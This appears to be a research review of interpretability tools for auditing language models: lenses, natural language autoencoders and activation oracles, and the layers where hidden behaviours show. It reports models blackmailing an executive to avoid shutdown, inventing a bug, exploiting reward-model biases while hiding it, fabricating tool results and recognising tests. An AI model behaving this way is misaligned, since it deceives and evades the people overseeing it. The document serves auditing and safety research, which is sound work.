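The lens could help auditors because a model may recognise a test or consider deception without writing anything about it. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

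Researchers deleted the directions for about 30 tokens of that second kind throughout the middle band. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour. An auditor who sees a clean result should therefore also check whether the model believed the scenario.

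In a coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. But the researchers selected these examples, and a reader who knows the outcome can easily find meaning in a list of tokens. Models with planted hidden behaviours are a stricter test because the correct finding is known in advance.

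Using an automated agent to interpret the lens reduces the influence of human interpretation. The researchers gave an agent lens readouts from a single layer, at 71% of the model's depth, and asked it to assess 18 statements about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. It did about as well on four transcripts as an agent using natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in full sentences, and worse on the other two. In one of those two, the model answers an English-speaking user in Russian, and the autoencoders had indicated that it represented the user as Russian before the first cue in the text. The lens readouts contained no Russian tokens at those positions. The answers counted as correct came from the autoencoder study, so the lens may have missed the information, or the autoencoders may have described something the model did not represent.

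### The part of the activation that the lens leaves out

At a typical position in the middle band, the lens directions for about 25 words are active above the level expected by chance. Together they account for no more than 10% of the activation's variance and leave the rest unexplained, though a component with 10% of the variance is still about a third as long as the whole vector (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

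The model does much of its processing in that remainder. In one experiment, researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them at about the right place, although no number appeared in the lens. The count became visible when the researchers asked how long a line was.

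In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and extracting answers from a text barely suffered. The lens therefore captures flexible reasoning much better than routine processing, and a harmful behaviour that training had made routine could take place mostly outside what it captures. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues make this point and do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

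The 10% figure depends partly on the definition of the readable part, called "J-space". J-space contains every activation that is a sum of a few lens directions with positive weights. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes J-space from the model's actual cognitive space, which J-space only approximates. For example, the lens can show "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot".

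To recover words that span several tokens, the researchers built a template lens from the average activation just before each of about 12,700 common words. It found multi-token concepts about as reliably as single-token ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer at too early a layer. A larger vocabulary might raise the readable share of the variance, but it would not necessarily cover the features that SAEs find outside the J-space. Those features mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

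### Whether the early layers or the lens cause the noise

The first third of Sonnet 4.5 may do work that has no verbal content, such as identifying parts of speech. Or it may already contain concepts that the lens cannot read, because J summarises the effect of so many later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

A mathematical analysis shows how the lens could miss such content. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare J with the best possible linear prediction of the model's average present and future final activation, y. The matrix for that prediction is

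W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If the activations h are Gaussian, J equals W*. Otherwise the lens has two sources of error. J differs from W* to the extent that h is not Gaussian, and even W* can't capture a curved relationship between h and y. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output.

Curvature can make the lens miss a dependence. Suppose a layer's activation is a single number h, distributed symmetrically around zero, and the later layers compute h². The derivative, 2h, averages to zero, so the lens would show nothing even though the output depends entirely on h. A model has more opportunities to compute something like this when more layers lie ahead.

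Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions influences the average, using the squared size of its Jacobian. Although the formula covers all future tokens, a small minority of pairs accounted for most of the influence. Many of these pairs linked a position to its own next-token prediction, especially in later layers. The others involved a few positions that influenced much of the later text or drew on much of the earlier text.

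The lens became significantly better at finding intermediate concepts when Yan and colleagues kept only the 10–20% of positions with the most influence and dropped the rest, which add noise. They also tried to separate next-token prediction from concept reading by including or excluding each position's effect on itself, but the two abilities improved and worsened together. This may help explain why the upper boundary of the middle band is hard to define.

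Two revised lenses provide more direct evidence about the early layers. One of them, *R-Lens*, keeps the Jacobian lens's formula but changes the backward pass through the model. It follows layerwise relevance propagation, an older method whose rules for assigning credit to earlier units let fewer errors build up. R-Lens gives clearer readouts in early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the Jacobian lens misses entirely.

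The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, handles noisy positions by grouping similar activations at each layer and computing a separate Jacobian for each group. It then combines the Jacobians into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

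The new lenses read the same activations as the original lens, so any real concept that only they recover was already in those activations. Early layers are therefore hard to read partly because of the original lens's limitations. It is less certain how much of the difficulty this explains, because filtering and learned weights can make readouts look more sensible without making them more faithful. Repeating the exchange experiments with concepts that only the new lenses find in early layers would help settle this.

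### Tests on smaller models

An independent test on GPT-2 seems to contradict the original result. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of the 23 tested in GPT-2 medium. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 to compute J made little difference.

The main score in this test was next-token recovery, on which the Jacobian lens also came last in the Anthropic study. The GPT-2 result therefore doesn't show that the lens fails to find intermediate concepts. The lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is more troubling because its formula is supposed to cover them. GPT-2 may be part of the reason, as the logit lens works unusually well on it. If a model's layers already share the output's coordinates, J has little to correct and can add errors.

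The GPT-2 test also revealed a flaw in rank-based scores. After the experimenter set the smallest 99% of J's entries to zero, the Jacobian lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers. Its output had become commas, spaces and other common tokens, whatever the prompt. Common tokens are often correct, so the lens scored well even though its output no longer depended on the activation.

*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter on a small independent website, reports better results from a test using intermediate concepts on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens, mainly in a middle band of layers. But on the two hardest sets of prompts, the Jacobian and logit lenses both scored near zero, at 0.039 and 0.031 for poetry and 0.053 and 0.003 for word association. These results support a readable middle band in a much smaller model, but suggest that the lens can read less there.

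### Two measures, two peaks

The most readable layer can change with the score, even when the model and lens stay the same. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer open-weight model, on passages whose language is obvious but never stated. In one version of the task, the model had to identify the language and look it up in a table. A control version used the same passage and table but didn't require identifying the language. Mazaheri measured how much more visible the language's name was in the lens when the task required it than in the control.

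One score is the percentile rank

R = 1 − n / (V − 1)

where V is the vocabulary size and n is the number of tokens ranked above the correct one. Another is logarithmic:

L = −log₁₀(1 + n)

With Qwen's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, they value the same improvements very differently:

| Improvement in rank | Gain in R | Gain in L |
|---|---|---|
| From 100,000th to 1,000th | 0.40 | 2 |
| From 1,000th to 1st | 0.004 | 3 |

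The percentile score rises sharply when a layer moves a word up from a very low rank, but barely changes when the word finally enters the short list a researcher would read. The difference between the tasks peaked at layer 26 when measured by R and at layer 41 when measured by L, which are 41% and 65% of the way through the model. Both layers lie within the range that the Anthropic study calls the workspace, but an auditor who could inspect only one would choose a different layer depending on the score.

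Causal tests suggested a later peak. Mazaheri took activations from a passage in another language, substituted them at the position where the model answers, and read the lens three to five layers later. On the logarithmic score, replacing activations at layer 39 transferred the other language at least 17 times as strongly as doing so at any tested layer below the middle window. On the percentile score, the effect was not clearly concentrated at any depth.

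These tests also offer a possible reason why early layers are hard to read even if the lens works properly. Most of the transfer at layer 39 came through attention, which gathers information about the language into the answer position. Before that happens, the answer position may lack much of this information, even if other positions have it. Mazaheri cautions that a weak effect in early layers doesn't prove the information is absent, because the replacement could destroy information stored in a different form.

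A linear probe detected the language even when the task didn't require it. Its accuracy ranged from 0.575 in the control task to 0.808 when the model had to name the language, compared with at most 0.090 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A classifier can therefore read information easily even when the name for that information ranks much lower in the lens.

A component that strongly changes the lens readout does not necessarily have a strong effect on the model's answer. Mazaheri found three components whose effects on the readout were within 12% of one another, but whose effects on the answer differed more than sevenfold.

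## Planted hidden behaviours: the layer at which an audit finds them

A model organism is a model with a planted hidden behaviour, which researchers use to check an auditing tool against a known answer. In one model organism, a tool that read activations just before the midpoint of the network revealed the motive behind dozens of odd habits. Versions of the tool trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network revealed some of the habits but not the motive. Tests on other model organisms suggest that the best layer depends on the behaviour and the method.

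### A model trained to exploit its graders

The organism is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden motive concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human ratings. The language model learns to produce answers that score well, so it can pick up the reward model's biases.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's two-stage training. The model first learned from a corpus that included synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford University paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt users, such as an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to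 act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

The model now puts chocolate in recipes, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions, among other things. To pass the audit, the auditor has to find the common cause of these habits, not just list them. The cause is that the model has learned about biases in reward models and exploits them. In the original version of this exercise, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, three of four research teams succeeded, using techniques that included SAEs, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data.

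### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English, then tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study.

The verbaliser is a full copy of the original model. Researchers prompt it to describe a vector, using a placeholder token in the prompt. They take an activation h from layer ℓ of the original model, rescale it and substitute it for the placeholder's embedding. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages of text, z.

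The reconstructor is a copy that stops after layer ℓ. It reads z without seeing h, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its last activation into an estimate, ĥ. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is sampled text and the error can't backpropagate through sampling. It receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

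Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would give 1. The Claude NLAs in the study reached 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require z to be true or even readable. A plain copy of the model writes nonsense at first because it has never received a layer-ℓ activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting too far from this starting point helped keep the text readable.

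Each NLA is trained for a single layer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers for four open models: 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, 32 and 41 for two sizes of Gemma 3, and 53 for Llama 3.3 70B. All are between two-thirds and three-quarters of the way through. Covering more layers takes a lot of computation. For the larger Gemma model, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, so repeating it for all 62 layers would take about three months on the same hardware.

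### The motive and the habits at different layers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their main Claude NLAs at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. For the organism, they chose a layer just before the midpoint because earlier work had found an SAE feature for reward-model bias there. The NLA's training text was generic and contained none of the documents about the Oxford paper.

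They tested it on nine prompts, which ranged from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe, and read the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. As training continued, the descriptions generally mentioned reward models and their biases more often. Some named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was generic. Mentions spiked about halfway through training, and the researchers could not explain why.

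Descriptions from NLAs trained at the two-thirds point often included particular biases but did not contain the reward-model terms. The earlier SAE work had found no features for reward-model bias at later layers either. Because two quite different tools gave similar results, the loss of the motive is less likely to be a quirk of NLAs.

The model may need the motive only to decide what to do. Once it has decided to add chocolate, the later layers have to write about chocolate but not about reward models. This would resemble the arithmetic in Opus 4.5, where each intermediate value affected the answer at its own depth. Alternatively, the motive may still be present at the later layer but make up too little of the activation to appear in a short description. Researchers could test this by deleting the reward-model direction at the later layer. If the habits stopped, that would mean the model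 had still been using the direction there.

The motive could also have come from the verbaliser. It started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford paper, and it could have added the name in response to a vaguer signal in the activation. The difference between layers makes this less of a worry. If the later NLAs also started from the organism, they had the same knowledge and still did not mention reward models. In that case, the activation must have contributed something, though perhaps nothing as specific as the name of a study.

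### Success rates of auditing agents

To see whether the descriptions help in a full investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the organism to an automated auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose this model because it had no knowledge of the original auditing exercise. The auditor could talk to the organism and, depending on the condition, use the NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the organism knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

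In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time when they had an NLA. Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent provoked one of the habits, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that attributed the habit to known biases in reward models.

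These rates are low for a single run, but auditors can repeat the investigation. If ten runs were independent, there would be a 72–80% chance that at least one succeeded. Real runs are probably not fully independent, because the same agent tends to make the same early guesses, and someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an earlier agent solved the same exercise in 13% of runs, and in 42% when an outer loop combined the findings of many parallel agents. That agent used a different set-up, which included data analysis, so its rates are not comparable with the newer ones.

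The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any condition, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at the same layer as the NLA and also on generic data. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. Agents in the earlier work had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the synthetic documents. An SAE learns features only from its training text, so a concept that rarely appears there may get no feature. An auditor can therefore find individual biases but miss the motive behind them, even at the right layer, if the tool cannot represent that motive.

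NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the organism's training data. They made no difference to agents that could search only the pretraining corpus, because a query such as "reward model" led to the Oxford documents almost at once. The agents limited to the pretraining corpus did better than those with the full data, which spent most of their effort on the later stages of training, where they expected the cause to be. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a habit with its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

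### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records referred to a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations, as were statements that recurred at several nearby tokens compared with isolated ones. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training.

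Auditors can check such statements against the text, but they have no equivalent check for statements about the model's motives. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective can't provide one. A description only has to contain enough information to single out an activation, and it can do that while being wrong about what the activation does. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA that started from deliberately false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normal one, although less than 1% of its statements were plausible. A high FVE at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions from that layer are accurate.

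Šekrst and Geld apply the same objection to tests of whether a model realises it is being evaluated. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions suggested such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but it could represent artificial wording or a familiar format rather than a belief about being tested. The descriptions also all come from one layer of Opus 4.6, so they would miss any awareness represented only at other layers.

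The makers of the Haiku organism know the correct answer, so they can tell that the middle-layer NLA identified a real motive. In an audit of an ordinary model, the same description would be a hypothesis that auditors need to test with another method.

### The rhyme that changed at one layer

One such test is to edit a description and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Earlier research had shown that Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme such as "rabbit" at the end of that line, before writing the second. In Opus 4.6, the NLA's description at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

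They changed the rabbit in this description to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ, gave a direction from "rabbit" to "mouse". They then steered Opus 4.6 at the line break, at the NLA's own layer:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

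Direct patching is a more exact test than adding a direction to the activation. It replaces the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier research had located the planning.

The choice of layer may explain the difference. If attention heads in Opus 4.6 carry most of the planned rhyme to later words before two-thirds of the way through the network, patching at that depth is too late. Steering could still work on the remaining layers because its strength is adjustable, while patching inserts the new plan only at its ordinary strength.

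But the comparison is between different models as well as different layers. Opus 4.6 may spread its plan over several tokens, or its NLA may reconstruct the activation too poorly for patching to work. That NLA had a lower FVE than those of the Haiku models throughout training. Patching Opus 4.6 at several layers, with an NLA for each, would separate these explanations.

### Secret words in other models

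Giving an existing NLA activations from layers it was not trained on takes less compute. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Qwen3-8B and an NLA trained on layer 24, about 69% of the way through the model. They tested it on 20 "taboo" organisms, each trained to keep a different word secret. For six of the words, including "snow", "ship" and "moon", the NLA's descriptions revealed the secret more reliably when its input came from an early layer.

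This is surprising because the early activations were unlike any the NLA was trained on, so it should have done worse on them. The result doesn't show that early layers are better in general, since Bazzani and Mossing single out these six words because they show the effect. They also inserted information themselves by adding the direction for a concept to layer 12, and found that the NLA described the concept more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24.

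The position in the text can matter as much as the layer. The descriptions revealed the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so an auditor who chose a good layer could still miss the word by reading the wrong token. But when Qwen3-8B invented a result to cover for a broken tool, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the fabrication.

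Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked for secret words by subtracting the original model's activation from the organism's and giving the verbaliser the difference. This kind of comparison, called model diffing, removes most of what the two models share, so the effect of the extra training stands out. Their NLAs recovered the secret for most of the taboo organisms without the organisms generating any text. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt.

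### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the oracle as a copy of the base model with some additional training on question-answering tasks. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's first layer and ask, for example, whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The study used activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, and presented the two options in both orders in case the oracle favoured the one that came last.

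Asking an oracle directly is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so when its description mentions a hidden motive, it has not been prompted to guess one.

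Two layer-by-layer comparisons favour the second half of the model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), benchmark performance peaked at layer 22, 62% of the way through the model, where it was 0.025 higher than at layer 18. Reading layers 21 to 25 together improved performance further. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested a related tool on six layers of Qwen3-4B, from 3 to 33, and found a mild but consistent advantage for middle-to-late layers, with the best word-level scores at layer 27. These results are averages over many kinds of question, so the best layer for a particular hidden behaviour could be different.

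### Three behaviours and several methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much audit results depend on the model organism. They trained 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

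The researchers instilled each behaviour in seven ways. Three used different training material: pairs of preferred and rejected answers, example conversations, or synthetic documents about the behaviour. Three more added unrelated data to each of these. The seventh changed or added a small share of the examples in the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. The researchers tuned the training so that organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Differences between them should then mostly reflect how easy the behaviour is to find inside the model.

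The main tests used model diffing. For the logit lens, a judge that knew the behaviour decided which of the top 100 tokens at each position were relevant, and the score was their total probability. For steering, researchers added the average difference between the two models' activations to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. An investigator model then compared the steered answers with normal ones and guessed the behaviour. For activation oracles, a similar investigator guessed the behaviour from the oracle's descriptions.

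OLMo has 16 layers. The researchers used layer 7, which is 47% of the way through, and the last two layers, 14 and 15. The oracles read only layers 7 and 14.

| Method | Layer 7 | Layers 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Little or nothing above noise | Clear signal, mainly for submarines |
| Steering | Considerably better for Italian food | Better for submarines |
| Activation oracles | Often works well | Layer 14 often works well; no consistent trend |

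Results could differ greatly even between neighbouring layers. In one submarine organism, trained only on example conversations, the lens gave relevant tokens a total probability of 0.003 at layer 14 and 0.687 at layer 15.

For Italian food, however, the logit lens had a higher raw score at layer 7 than at layer 14 in six of the seven organisms, and a higher one than at layer 15 in all seven. Szablewski and colleagues treated the layer 7 scores as noise because of a control in which each judge also scored organisms trained for the other behaviours. If the judge for Italian food finds "relevant" tokens in a submarine organism, a similar score in an Italian-food organism means little. The advantage of late layers therefore comes mostly from one behaviour, and partly from this correction.

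Steering may have worked best at different depths because the behaviours differ. A fixation on submarines largely amounts to making one word more likely, which late layers can do directly. Favouring Italian food may depend on an earlier choice between dishes, which could lead to many different words. Nobody has tested this explanation, and three behaviours are too few to establish a rule.

The lack of a trend for activation oracles is consistent with the peak at 62% depth in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Szablewski and colleagues tested oracles at 47% and 93%, so a peak between them would not appear in their data. Their results do show that the choice between a middle and a late layer can matter a great deal for one organism, but the better layer for that organism doesn't predict the better layer for another.

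The training method could matter more than the layer. The oracle-based investigator found the behaviour in 41.1% of cases on average for the trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues also trained fresh models of the other architecture to imitate the organisms' answers. These imitators showed the behaviour about as often, but the investigator found it in only 16.3% of cases. Organisms made by altering the original preference training were also among the hardest to audit. A layer that reveals the behaviour in an organism whose training makes it easy to audit may therefore reveal much less in a model that acquired the same behaviour more naturally.

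### Why the best layer overstates an auditor's chances

For its main scores, *The Model Organism Lottery* takes each organism's highest score across two layers for the oracles and across three for steering and the lenses. This favours lucky measurements. Suppose a method's true score is 0.30 at each of three layers and random error has a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of three independent measurements will then be about 0.38 on average. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals for the oracles do not account for this selection.

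Random error is probably the smaller problem in this study. For the oracles, the researchers ran about 120 investigations per organism at each layer. If these were independent and the true success rate were 40% at both layers, choosing the better layer would raise the measured rate by only two or three percentage points. The runs shared some evidence, so the actual error is larger, but it is unlikely to explain the big differences between layers.

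The larger problem would remain even with perfect measurements, because the best layer depends on the behaviour and the auditor doesn't know the behaviour. Suppose that a method has these success rates:

| | Middle layer | Late layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The method will score 0.65 if a study reports the best layer for each behaviour. But an auditor who always uses the late layer will succeed 45% of the time, and one who always uses the middle layer will succeed 35% of the time.

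The auditor could read both layers, but would then have two sets of findings and wouldn't know the true behaviour, so couldn't use it to choose between them. In the study, the researcher learns which layer did best only after the judge compares each guess with the true behaviour. Reading more layers also produces more false leads. If each layer has a 5% chance of suggesting a behaviour that isn't there, and these errors are independent, three layers have a 14% chance of producing at least one false lead.

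The win rates for the Haiku organism have a similar limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew where earlier work had found the reward-model feature and trained their NLA at that layer. An auditor without this knowledge would probably have used the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, where the descriptions named only the biases. The 12–15% therefore measures how well NLAs work when someone has already found a good layer. The agents' success rate with the later NLA would be a better estimate for an audit without that knowledge.

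A fairer test would choose the layer on one set of organisms and report the score on others that have different behaviours and training methods. Researchers could also decide in advance how to combine layers. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that reads layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3-8B together. It recovered the six secret words more reliably than the single-layer version and did about as well or better on their other tests.

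Combining layers doesn't fully remove the choice of layer, because this NLA is still trained to reconstruct only layer 24. It is rewarded for mentioning something from another layer only if that helps predict the activation at layer 24. Its description could therefore still miss a motive that the model represents in its middle layers and then drops, as the Haiku organism may do. Bazzani and Mossing also trained versions to reconstruct five layers, from 8 to 24, but found no clear benefit on their tests, none of which involved a hidden motive of this kind.

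## Harmful requests: recognised at one depth, refused at another

In the Haiku organism, an NLA found the hidden motive just before the midpoint of the network, but in later layers it found only the habits. Chat models show a similar split between layers when they refuse harmful requests. By the middle layers, a probe can usually detect that a request is harmful, but later layers still affect whether the model refuses it. Studies from 2026 broadly support this order, but they locate the neurons and weights involved at quite different depths.

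### One later layer can change the answer

Some of the best evidence comes from models that skip layers to save computation. For each token, a small trained network called a router chooses which layers to run, and a substitute that needs much less computation replaces the others. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied FlexiDepth, a version of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B Instruct that can skip any of its last 16 layers. FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 41.67% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 8.33% for the full model.

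When Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run every layer while it processed the prompt, the rate fell to 9.6%. Running every layer only while it generated the answer had much less effect, leaving the rate at 36.4%. In a test where the original rate was 50.0%, they also restored one layer at a time during prompt processing. Restoring layer 18 or 20 reduced the rate to 21.9%, while restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9% and restoring layer 32 had no effect. Li and Harris number the layers from 1, so layers 18 and 20 are 55% and 61% of the way through the model.

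To test whether these layers simply help the model recognise harmful requests, Li and Harris trained a linear probe at every layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using the activation at the prompt's last token. On new prompts, the probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.946. Layer 16 is at 48% of the model's depth and comes before all the layers that FlexiDepth can skip, so information about whether a prompt was harmful was largely available before any skipping began.

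They then changed only one later decision, whether to run or skip a single layer while the model read the prompt. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, which the layer 16 probe clearly classed as harmful. The model refused when it ran layer 21 and wrote the report when it skipped that layer. Another prompt asked for an exposé based on unverified online claims, which the probe also classed as harmful. The model refused when it ran layer 20 and complied when it skipped that layer.

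Skipping one layer changed a refusal to a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer. In one other combination, running a missing layer changed a harmful answer to a refusal. In another 170, the model refused either way. Skipping a layer therefore removed only 6 of 176 refusals, about 3%, so no single late layer works as a general switch for refusal. Li and Harris counted a change only if two automatic judges agreed on it, which makes the seven cases more reliable but may have left out some real changes.

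The model much more often gave a harmful answer despite a clear danger signal. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 classified them as harmful.

Li and Harris also tested whether the activation at layer 16 affects refusal. In a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws, they replaced the activation at the last prompt token with one from a matching request about exploiting them. The model first refused to provide tutorials, then explained how developers can make repairs. A random vector of the same length didn't produce this refusal. The replacement made the model more likely to refuse without changing how it interpreted the task. But this is one example, and the activation could have contained an early tendency to refuse as well as a sign of harm.

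SafeDepth is a router that Li and Harris trained on whether complete answers were safe. It reduced harmful answers from FlexiDepth's 41.67% to 30.21% with about a quarter less computation, so safety depends on which layers run, not just how many. The full model was still much safer, at 8.33%.

### What an update carries and what it adds

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured attention and the MLP separately within layers, comparing 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

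Let x be the residual stream before a layer, a the update from attention and m the update from the MLP. Weng and colleagues first trained probes on the updates alone, to find out whether each one carries information about harm. They then measured how much each update improves a probe on the whole stream:

gain from attention = AUROC(x + a) − AUROC(x)

gain from the MLP = AUROC(x + a + m) − AUROC(x + a)

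Suppose a probe on the MLP's update has an AUROC of 0.90, while a probe on the stream scores 0.95 both before and after the MLP. The update carries information about harm that the stream already contained, so it adds nothing new. A researcher who probed only the update might wrongly conclude that the MLP had recognised the harm.

In all 36 models, probes on attention updates did better on average than probes on MLP updates, and the difference was largest in the early layers. Attention also improved the probe's performance on the residual stream, mostly in early layers, while the MLP had almost no effect or made it slightly worse.

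The architecture helps explain why models recognise harmful requests at one depth and refuse them at another. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron cannot compare tokens. It can respond to "bomb" at that word, but it can distinguish building a bomb from defusing one only if attention has copied information about the verb to that position.

Later layers can also add little to a probe that is already nearly perfect. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts harmful prompts into ten categories, such as harassment. Its average AUROC was already 0.903 at the first layer and rose only to 0.937 at layer 22. Such a high score after one layer suggests that much of the early signal comes from vocabulary. A probe may therefore detect harm at an earlier layer than the one where the model represents what the request means.

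To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues used the logit lens to compare words that typically begin a refusal with words that typically begin a helpful answer:

R(h) = log Σ exp(z) over refusal tokens − log Σ exp(z) over compliance tokens

where z is a token's score when the lens reads the activation h. An update's "refusal writing" is the change in R when the model adds it to the stream, averaged over harmful prompts, minus the same average over harmless prompts. If an MLP raises R by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, its refusal writing is 2. If it raises R by 3 on both, the result is 0, because the MLP makes refusal more likely whatever the request.

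In all 18 instruct models, MLPs contributed more than attention to writing the refusal signal. They also contributed more than the MLPs in the matching base model in every pair, but probes did not get systematically better at detecting harm. The base models' activations already separated harmful from harmless requests, and further training mainly strengthened the link from that information to refusal.

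Refusal writing also seemed to move towards the output. The last quarter of the network supplied 23% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing in the median base model and 64% in the median instruct model. The logit lens works best near the output, so it could make writing look late in any model. But the base models' 23% is about what an even spread would give, so the lens can't fully explain the shift.

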